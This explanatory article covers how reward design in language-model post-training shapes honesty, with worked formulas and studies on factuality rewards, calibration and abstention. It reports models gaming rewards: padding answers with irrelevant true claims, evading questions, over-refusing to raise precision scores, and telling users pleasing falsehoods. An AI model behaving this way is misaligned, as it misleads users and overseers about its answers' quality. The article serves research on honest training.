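# Training AI models on one objective or several, and the effect on honesty

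## Training signals and the meanings of honesty

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trains it to answer questions well in a second phase called post-training. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more common. The score, or set of scores, that training aims to increase is called the training signal. Each quality the developer wants more of, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, is an objective. A signal can measure one objective or several, and the choice matters for honesty because a model scored partly on pleasing people can raise its score by telling them pleasant falsehoods.

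### From score to behavior

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from examples to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses this technique to train the models in ChatGPT. Engineers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate each response, then update the model to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the low-rated ones less likely.

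A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability, so a whole answer has a probability too. That gives the update something to act on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils it down to one line, which for a whole answer reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when it sees $x$. The gradient term is the direction to adjust those numbers to make the answer more likely. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the answer was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect.

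Many recipes add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but otherwise the developer's wishes influence the model at this stage only through $\Psi$. The formula doesn't include what the model believed when it wrote the answer, so a true sentence gets the same training signal whether the model knew it was true or guessed.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest grader is a rule. Lambert's example is a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the grader runs the model's solution against tests with known results. Researchers call training with such graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it was central to developing the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024 onward.

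Even these rewards often measure more than one thing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The developers used no learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen such graders lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

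Most questions have no answer key, though. No program can check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, or whether advice to a nervous public speaker is kind. For such questions, developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. They fit it to a large set of prompts, each with two answers and a judge's choice between them.

The standard way to do the fitting is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the judge's choice is a noisy reading of the difference between two scores. With $y_c$ for the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ for the one the judge rejected:

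$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the two answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores strongly in the other direction.

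A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that developers should test on new comparisons and on the behavior it produces, rather than as an absolute measure.

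Judges choose between answers under instructions and time pressure. The case that matters most for honesty is that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The data doesn't show when this has happened. In the ideal case, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the score approximates a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists an answer's qualities (accuracy, clarity, tone and so on) and $\mathbf{w}$ holds their true importance. But each label records only which answer won, not which quality decided it, so the reward model has to infer that from patterns across many pairs. A developer who trains on "human preference" as if it were one objective is therefore usually training on several, in proportions that nobody chose.

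### Better than the neighbors

Raw scores make a poor $\Psi$. If every answer to an easy question scores 1, there is no reason to push all of them up. What training needs is the advantage, meaning how much better an answer scored than some baseline. Older methods train an extra network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's baseline:

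$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Implementations use a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and they differ in how they compute the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The numbers below use the population standard deviation and ignore the constant.

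A model answers a math question eight times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, the mean reward drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33, so the right answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

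Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the signal from questions where nearly all the answers get the same score. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division, which would leave the lone right answer with 0.875. Lambert points out that dropping it has a drawback, because the model may have the most to learn from questions it almost never gets right.

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question, so it can reinforce a false answer that scores better than the rest. If all eight answers to a question are false and the reward includes some credit for a pleasing tone, the most pleasing answer gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

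### Truthful, honest, calibrated

People use "honest" loosely for at least three properties of a model, and a training signal can improve one while leaving the others alone. The cleanest definitions of two of them come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. For every statement $S$:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S) \qquad\qquad \text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

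Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes to be true. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any deep sense, but a thinner notion of belief is enough for most purposes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world.

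A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers together, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

A single factual question can show how honesty, truthfulness and calibration differ. The astronomer Johann Galle found the planet Neptune in 1846. Suppose a model asked for the year assigns the highest probability to 1864. If it answers 1864, it is honest but not truthful. Suppose another model gives 1846 a 40% probability, spreads the rest over nearby years, and answers that the year was certainly 1846. The date is true, and the answer is honest by the definition of Friedl and colleagues, because 1846 was the model's best guess.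 But "certainly" overstates the model's confidence. If it uses that word whenever its best guess has a 40% probability, and such guesses are right 40% of the time, then 60% of those answers will be wrong.

The most awkward case is a model that believes the answer is 1864 but gives the correct answer, 1846, because it has learned that graders want 1846. Its answer is truthful but dishonest, and a grader with an answer key gives it full marks.

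*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap. It first elicits a model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. Ren and colleagues also argue that many earlier tests of "honesty" measured accuracy, which would explain why models that did well on them still lied readily on this one. The models tested date from early 2025, so the scores are old, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies.

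Evans and colleagues favor rewarding truthfulness rather than honesty, for the practical reason that a checker can compare a statement with the world without reading the system's beliefs. They also identify a loophole in rewarding honesty. If false statements earn reward and the system must believe what it says, training can teach it to believe the falsehoods.

Friedl and colleagues argue that truthfulness may be too much to require, because no system knows everything, while even an ignorant one can honestly report its best guess. They prove that in suitable environments the two requirements are equivalent for a capable enough system with enough information, because its best guesses are always correct. But they also prove that rewarding true answers does not necessarily produce an honest system.

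Evans and colleagues point out that a system that makes no statements satisfies both properties perfectly, because it never says anything false and never lies. So a developer who wants a useful model to be honest must also give it at least some incentive to answer from the start.

### One score or several

Suppose a user writes that Galle found Neptune in 1864 and asks the model to confirm it, and the model replies that the year was 1846. On a scale from 0 to 1, illustrative grades for that reply might be 1 for truth, 0.8 for helpfulness, and 0.3 for the user's approval, since people tend to dislike being corrected. A single-objective signal for truth uses only the truth grade. A multi-objective signal combines all three, most simply by multiplying each grade by a weight and adding the results.

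The weights can decide which answer scores higher. A false reply that cheerfully confirms 1864 might get 0 for truth, 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for approval. With equal weights, the correction scores higher, 0.70 to 0.37. With weights of 0.7 on approval, 0.2 on truth and 0.1 on helpfulness, the false reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.49. In a GRPO group of just these two, the higher-scoring reply gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however narrow the margin.

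The best-known list of objectives for an assistant is "helpful, honest, and harmless", which Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021 as a working definition of an AI aligned with human values. They chose the three words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want. They expected the objectives to conflict, so that the best behavior would be a compromise. They defined honesty broadly, to include accurate information, calibration, and candor about the model's own abilities. They also thought honesty was the most objective of the three, so developers might be able to train more of it without human judges. Yet their interface typically asked people to pick the more helpful *and* honest of two responses, which combined two objectives in a single choice.

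Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), kept "helpful, honest and harmless" as its definition but left honesty out of its title, and acknowledged that its work on honesty was "just scratching the surface". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, keeps the idea in different words. It summarizes the goal as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

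Developers of production models now routinely train on many signals at once. In 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear), OpenAI wrote that its training signals include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, its published description of intended behavior. It added that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting model. The list names correctness but not honesty, though the Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

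Open technical reports describe similar mixtures. DeepSeek's engineers finished R1 with a stage that added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based ones, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using automatic checkers where answers could be right or wrong and, elsewhere, a reward model that also penalized excessive length. Other developers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, have a language model assess each one, and combine the results into a single number. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

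A developer who wants an honest model can therefore score the model only on honesty, make honesty one part of a combined score, or give honesty its own reward, separate from the combined score for the rest of the answer.

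## Training on truthfulness alone

The simplest way to train a model toward honesty is to score it only on whether its statements are true. Truth is easier to define and check than overall goodness, and the model can't raise its score by sacrificing truth for something else. But because the score omits other qualities, models trained this way have avoided false statements by writing very little and by switching to subjects they knew better than the ones they were asked about.

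### The case for a single target

Evans and colleagues favor truthfulness partly because it is a clearer research target than alignment, the broader goal of giving an AI system the aims its user wants it to have. They observed in 2021 that alignment researchers had not settled on a definition of alignment after five years of technical work. People mostly agree on what makes a statement true, even when they disagree about particular facts.

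Truthfulness is also easier to monitor than other behavior, because statements are a small and orderly part of what an AI system can do. Simple software can transcribe them, sort them by topic and compare some of them with reference texts, and human workers can check others. A system that runs a city's power grid or steers a swarm of drones may act in ways that only a second sophisticated system could follow.

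Evans and colleagues deliberately limit their target to what they call narrow truthfulness, which only requires avoiding false statements. A system can meet this standard and still mislead people with carefully chosen truths or give unclear answers. Evans and colleagues would like systems to avoid those faults too, but they think a standard that covered them would be too vague to enforce. They propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. To train for this, a developer could have careful evaluators penalize falsehoods by clear criteria, such as scientific accuracy, though the results would depend on how well the evaluators judge.

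They don't recommend truth as the only reward, though. Besides the loophole of staying silent, they point out that the standard can be too strict, because it could disqualify a system that gave a very useful answer with one unimportant detail wrong.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has taken the idea of a single target further through his nonprofit, LawZero, which is developing a design called Scientist AI. THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes the early plan for a system that gives probabilities instead of definite answers and can block a separate AI agent's actions when it judges them too risky. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero blames sycophancy on the way developers train assistants. It argues that training a model to please people trains it to choose outputs for their consequences, which can also produce goals that nobody intended.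 The core of Scientist AI, the Predictor, has "a single overarching aim", to model the world accurately.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team led by Bengio, makes the argument formally. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement $S$ after taking the data $D$ into account:

$$P(S \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability of the statement before seeing the data, and $P(D \mid S)$ is the probability of the data if the statement is true. A predictor that matched this target would report 40% for a statement that the evidence makes 40% likely, even if the person asking hoped for a different answer.

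Ordinary training text mixes facts with things people merely said, so the designers also change the data. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a pipeline that writes verified facts in one syntax and people's claims in another. The data might state as fact that Galle found Neptune in 1846, and separately record that a user wrote 1864. Developers could then ask for the probability that a statement is true, instead of a prediction of what a person would write. According to the summary, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

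Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that the predictor is trained without reinforcement learning. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and propose increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. One advantage of a pure predictor is that it can't improve its score by switching to an easier subject, because the person asking chooses the statement.

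The predictor's usefulness therefore depends on what people build around it. The safety argument covers misalignment arising inside the predictor, but people could still make the predictor part of an agent. Bengio believes he can now turn it into a capable agent without losing the guarantees. Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, reports that critics object that the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing so fast.

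### What happens to the qualities left out

Economists worked on the problem of incomplete rewards long before chatbots existed. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. When tasks compete for a worker's attention, a fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus for the measured tasks.

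That remedy relies on people willingly doing some of the unmeasured work. The closest equivalent in a language model is the habits it learned in earlier training, which further training can erode.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. A person's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but the machine's reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The attributes also draw on a common resource: only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and the cost $C$ rises with every attribute. If the machine keeps increasing its reward until it settles at a state $s^*$, then

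$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the reward omits.}$$

Suppose the reward omits relevance, and relevance is still above its minimum. Lowering relevance frees some of the resource, which the machine can use to increase an attribute that is rewarded. This raises the reward, so the machine had not yet maximized it.

A second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. It assumes that, for any level of true utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no surplus of the rewarded attributes can make up for an extreme shortage of an omitted one. Under that assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person's utility can fall below any given level. The paper also considers remedies, including letting the person revise the reward as side effects appear.

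Training a language model meets these conditions only in part. Developers stop after a limited number of steps and often penalize drift from the starting model. Truth and relevance also compete only when the model knows less about the question than about a related subject, or when a complete answer would require more than it knows. The theorem is a reason to expect pressure on qualities the objective omits, but experiments are needed to measure how much those qualities decline.

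### Why one true claim can rival fifty

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran into the problem while training a model to write accurate long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, only 45% of its claims were correct on average.

A several-paragraph biography has no answer key, so the researchers scored answers with an automatic checker called VeriScore. A language model first splits the answer into short, verifiable claims. Software then searches Google for evidence on each claim, and a language model labels the claim supported or unsupported based on the results. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow when training needs scores for thousands of answers. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

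Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. The obvious measure of truthfulness is precision, $F/T$. It gives a perfect score to an answer with one true claim and the same score to an answer with fifty true claims, although the second is far harder to write. The full reward for a correctly formatted answer $y$ is

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

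and a badly formatted answer gets −1. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero. The second rewards detail, with each extra true claim worth less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better overall than a reference answer from the untrained model.

The added 1 has the useful side effect of breaking the tie between one claim and fifty. The table shows the calculation for some invented answers, using natural logarithms.

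| Answer | $F$ | $T$ | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ | With detail term, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Fifty claims, all true | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Fifty claims, half true | 25 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Thirty true claims on another subject | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

An answer with fifty claims, all true, now scores higher than a single true claim, but a realistic long answer may not. The untrained model's answers averaged 23.5 supported claims and 22.1 unsupported ones. An answer with 24 supported and 22 unsupported claims would score 0.51, almost the same as a single true claim. The detail term fixes this, but it doesn't help with the answer in the last row, where every claim is true and none answers the question.

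The last row resembles a real answer from an early experiment. When the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney, added that few details of his work were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### What each part of the reward did

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues generated about 7,000 fact-seeking prompts. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 of them, then used the rest for reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained several versions of the model using different parts of the reward. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with the untrained model's, so a win rate below 50% means the answers got worse overall.

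| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
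| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the answers became less relevant and won only 43.5% of the comparisons. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because the adjusted precision term favors longer answers of equal accuracy.

The version with a detail reward is more worrying, because a developer who watched only the factuality scores would have picked it as the best. It had the highest precision in the table and made many more true claims than the untrained model, yet it won only 36.9% of comparisons. The researchers found that it had padded its answers with general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

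Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision only 1.6 points lower than when training on precision alone. The bonus is only 0.1, but among answers of about equal accuracy it can determine which ones GRPO reinforces. Giving more weight to detail brought the padding back. Chen and colleagues chose precision plus relevance for their main model.

The method that worked rewarded relevance as well as truth. The relevance term is based on which answer is better overall, so it acts as a small reward for helpfulness. Automatic judges produced all of these scores, which weakens the evidence. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation to reduce the risk of fitting one judge's quirks, but they did not have humans check the results.

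Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, ran a comparable test at the Chinese company Baidu. Their truthfulness reward is the average score that a small reward model gives to an answer's claims. A separate reward gives the model credit for stating facts on a checklist. These are facts that the untrained model had already produced in eight sampled answers and that Wikipedia confirmed.

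With truthfulness as the only factual reward, the 14-billion-parameter model's precision on the LongWiki benchmark rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but its recall, a measure of how much of the relevant information an answer covers, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other benchmarks recall rose slightly, but judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in only 36.8% of comparisons on one and 15.3% on the other. When the checklist had half the weight, judges preferred the trained model's answers in 94.6% and 65.5% of comparisons, and precision on LongWiki was 55.2%. Small rewards for general quality, length and format were used throughout, but they didn't prevent the losses from training on truthfulness alone.

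A model trained with only the checklist won 95.0% and 81.5% of comparisons on the same two benchmarks, but its precision on LongWiki fell slightly below the untrained model's.

### Brief and evasive answers

A stricter truth reward can make models say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if a language model judged every claim in it supported, and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting faults and thin answers.

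Under an all-or-nothing rule, each extra claim lowers an answer's chance of earning the point. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of earning the point, and one with twenty has a 36% chance. The short answer has the higher expected reward, 0.57 to 0.36, even if it takes the full penalty for thinness and the long one takes none.

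The trained models became terse. Wang and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, on three benchmarks of long answers. With their preferred version of the method, the average number of claims per answer fell by between a third and three fifths. For Qwen3-4B on biographies, it fell from 16.6 to 8.0, while the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. That model also learned to refuse about 30% of the biography questions. The test counted an answer with no claims as fully correct, so refusals raised the score for whole answers. Some of those refusals were surely right, since refusing is better than making up a biography.

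On short trivia questions, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its rate of right answers barely changed. The rate of right answers rose substantially only later. Declining to answer is easier to learn than answering more questions correctly, so a truth reward is likely to produce caution first.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to get fuller answers. One rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This reward didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones. The other rewarded the number of claims, which made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. Neither worked as well as Meta's relevance term, but it is hard to tell why because the studies used different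 models, judges and rewards.

### Do the gains hold up?

Each of these results comes from researchers testing their own method. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt five methods, including Meta's, and found much less improvement. The other four were FLAME and FactAlign, which learn from answers that their developers rated in advance, and KnowRL and FAITH, which use reinforcement learning on short questions.

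They first repeated each method in its original setting, and no method's results reproduced in full. For example, FLAME's gain in factuality held up, but the claim that it preserved helpfulness did not. Its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, compared with the 51.2% originally reported.

KnowRL's published gain also reappeared, but mostly because the model refused to answer more often. On a set of 500 short questions, the released model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 5.71%, up from 2.00% before training. The share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

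Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models on the same questions. The scores changed little, as the results for biographies show. The last column excludes supported claims that another language model classified as irrelevant to the question.

| Method | Claims per answer | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims only (%) |
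|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| Meta's method | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it mostly stopped writing biographies. Its answers averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, and the change came from fine-tuning on short answers before reinforcement learning began. Apart from that artifact, Meta's method made the only statistically significant improvement on any of the four test sets, a small gain of 0.017 on a 0-to-1 score that combines precision and coverage after irrelevant claims are removed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Meta's method lost about 18 points of accuracy. Nearly all of that loss was already present after the initial fine-tuning.

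The reproduction also supports the worry about padding. About Meta's method, it found that 36% of the biographies contained at least one claim that was true but irrelevant, and that the reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues give examples from a first run that had accidentally left out the relevance term. In one, the model was asked about a humorist named Shaolin. It said that it might not have any information, then described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the answer scored 0.84 on the factuality term. The model behaved much the same in a second run with the relevance term restored.

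But the 36% figure doesn't prove that the reward caused the padding. Such claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies from every method that produced long answers, so Meta's method was at the low end. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for Meta's model. On a second set of general questions, precision fell more for Meta's model, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. On claims where two human annotators agreed, the irrelevance filter was right about 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true amount of padding was probably smaller.

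The test of Meta's method was also weak. Amatya and colleagues trained the model for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run can't show what full training on that reward would do. The researchers say that it tests a tenth of the training budget rather than the method. They also did only one training run for each method.

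Their findings about measurement don't depend on the length of training, so they also apply to the earlier gains. Two runs of the claim checker on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the open web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. A gain of 23 points, like the one Chen and colleagues reported for their main model, is still large next to that noise when the same checker scores both models. But "precision" means the share of claims that a particular search found evidence for, which isn't quite the same as the share that are true.

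### When truth labels carry something else

Training a model only on truth labels may teach it something besides truthfulness. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, a set of science questions, and a set of simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They used base models of three sizes, for twelve combinations in all. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

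In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with the size of the model. It also varied by topic: left-leaning statements scored much higher on labor unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

A gap like this isn't always a mistake. If one statement in a pair relies on a false claim about the climate, a truthfulness reward should score the other higher. But many political statements, such as "taxes should be lower", are about what governments ought to do and can't be fact-checked. The reward model still scores them, using whatever associations it has learned, so using it to train a chatbot would reward those associations along with accuracy.

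Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the political lean. The first was that the training data contained openly political examples. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, and the lean remained after the researchers removed them. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones might share patterns of wording, such as more negations. A simple model that used only short runs of words showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, but no clear match on the other three collections. The researchers suggest that the reward models may have picked up political associations from the text they were trained on before any truthfulness training.

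The study is from 2024, and its largest truthfulness reward model had 6.9 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about current systems. A language model wrote the political statements and may have introduced its own biases. Fulay and colleagues measured only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them to see whether its answers would show the same lean.

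## Rewarding correct answers and stated confidence together

When a developer trains a model on the sum of two rewards, raising one often lowers the other. Correctness and calibration can be an exception, at least on questions that a grader can check. A developer can add a reward for correct answers to a reward for accurately stated confidence, so that the model scores highest by pursuing both. This depends heavily on the formula, because some formulas that look almost the same give a deliberate mistake a higher score than an honest attempt.

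### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that declining to answer is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none.

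Under GRPO, this encourages guessing. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, and seven of the responses are "I don't know." If the eighth is a correct guess, training makes guessing more likely and declining less likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight responses score the same, so training doesn't discourage guessing.

Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks, because developers choose data and methods partly by the scores their models get. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far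 fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. The developer picks a confidence threshold $t$ and scores responses like this:

$$\text{right: } 1 \qquad\quad \text{"I don't know": } 0 \qquad\quad \text{wrong: } -\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

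$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. A threshold of 0 brings back ordinary grading.

No single threshold suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, using a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered accuracy. GPT-5's, for instance, fell from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1 per error, however, GPT-5's score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty.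 Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Scoring a stated probability

The abstention rule only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. A stated probability gives the user more information, and a developer can score it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking forecasts.

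Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states. The Brier score is the squared gap between them, $(q-c)^2$, and lower is better. If the answer's real chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The stated confidence affects only the term $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. So for any given answer, the model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

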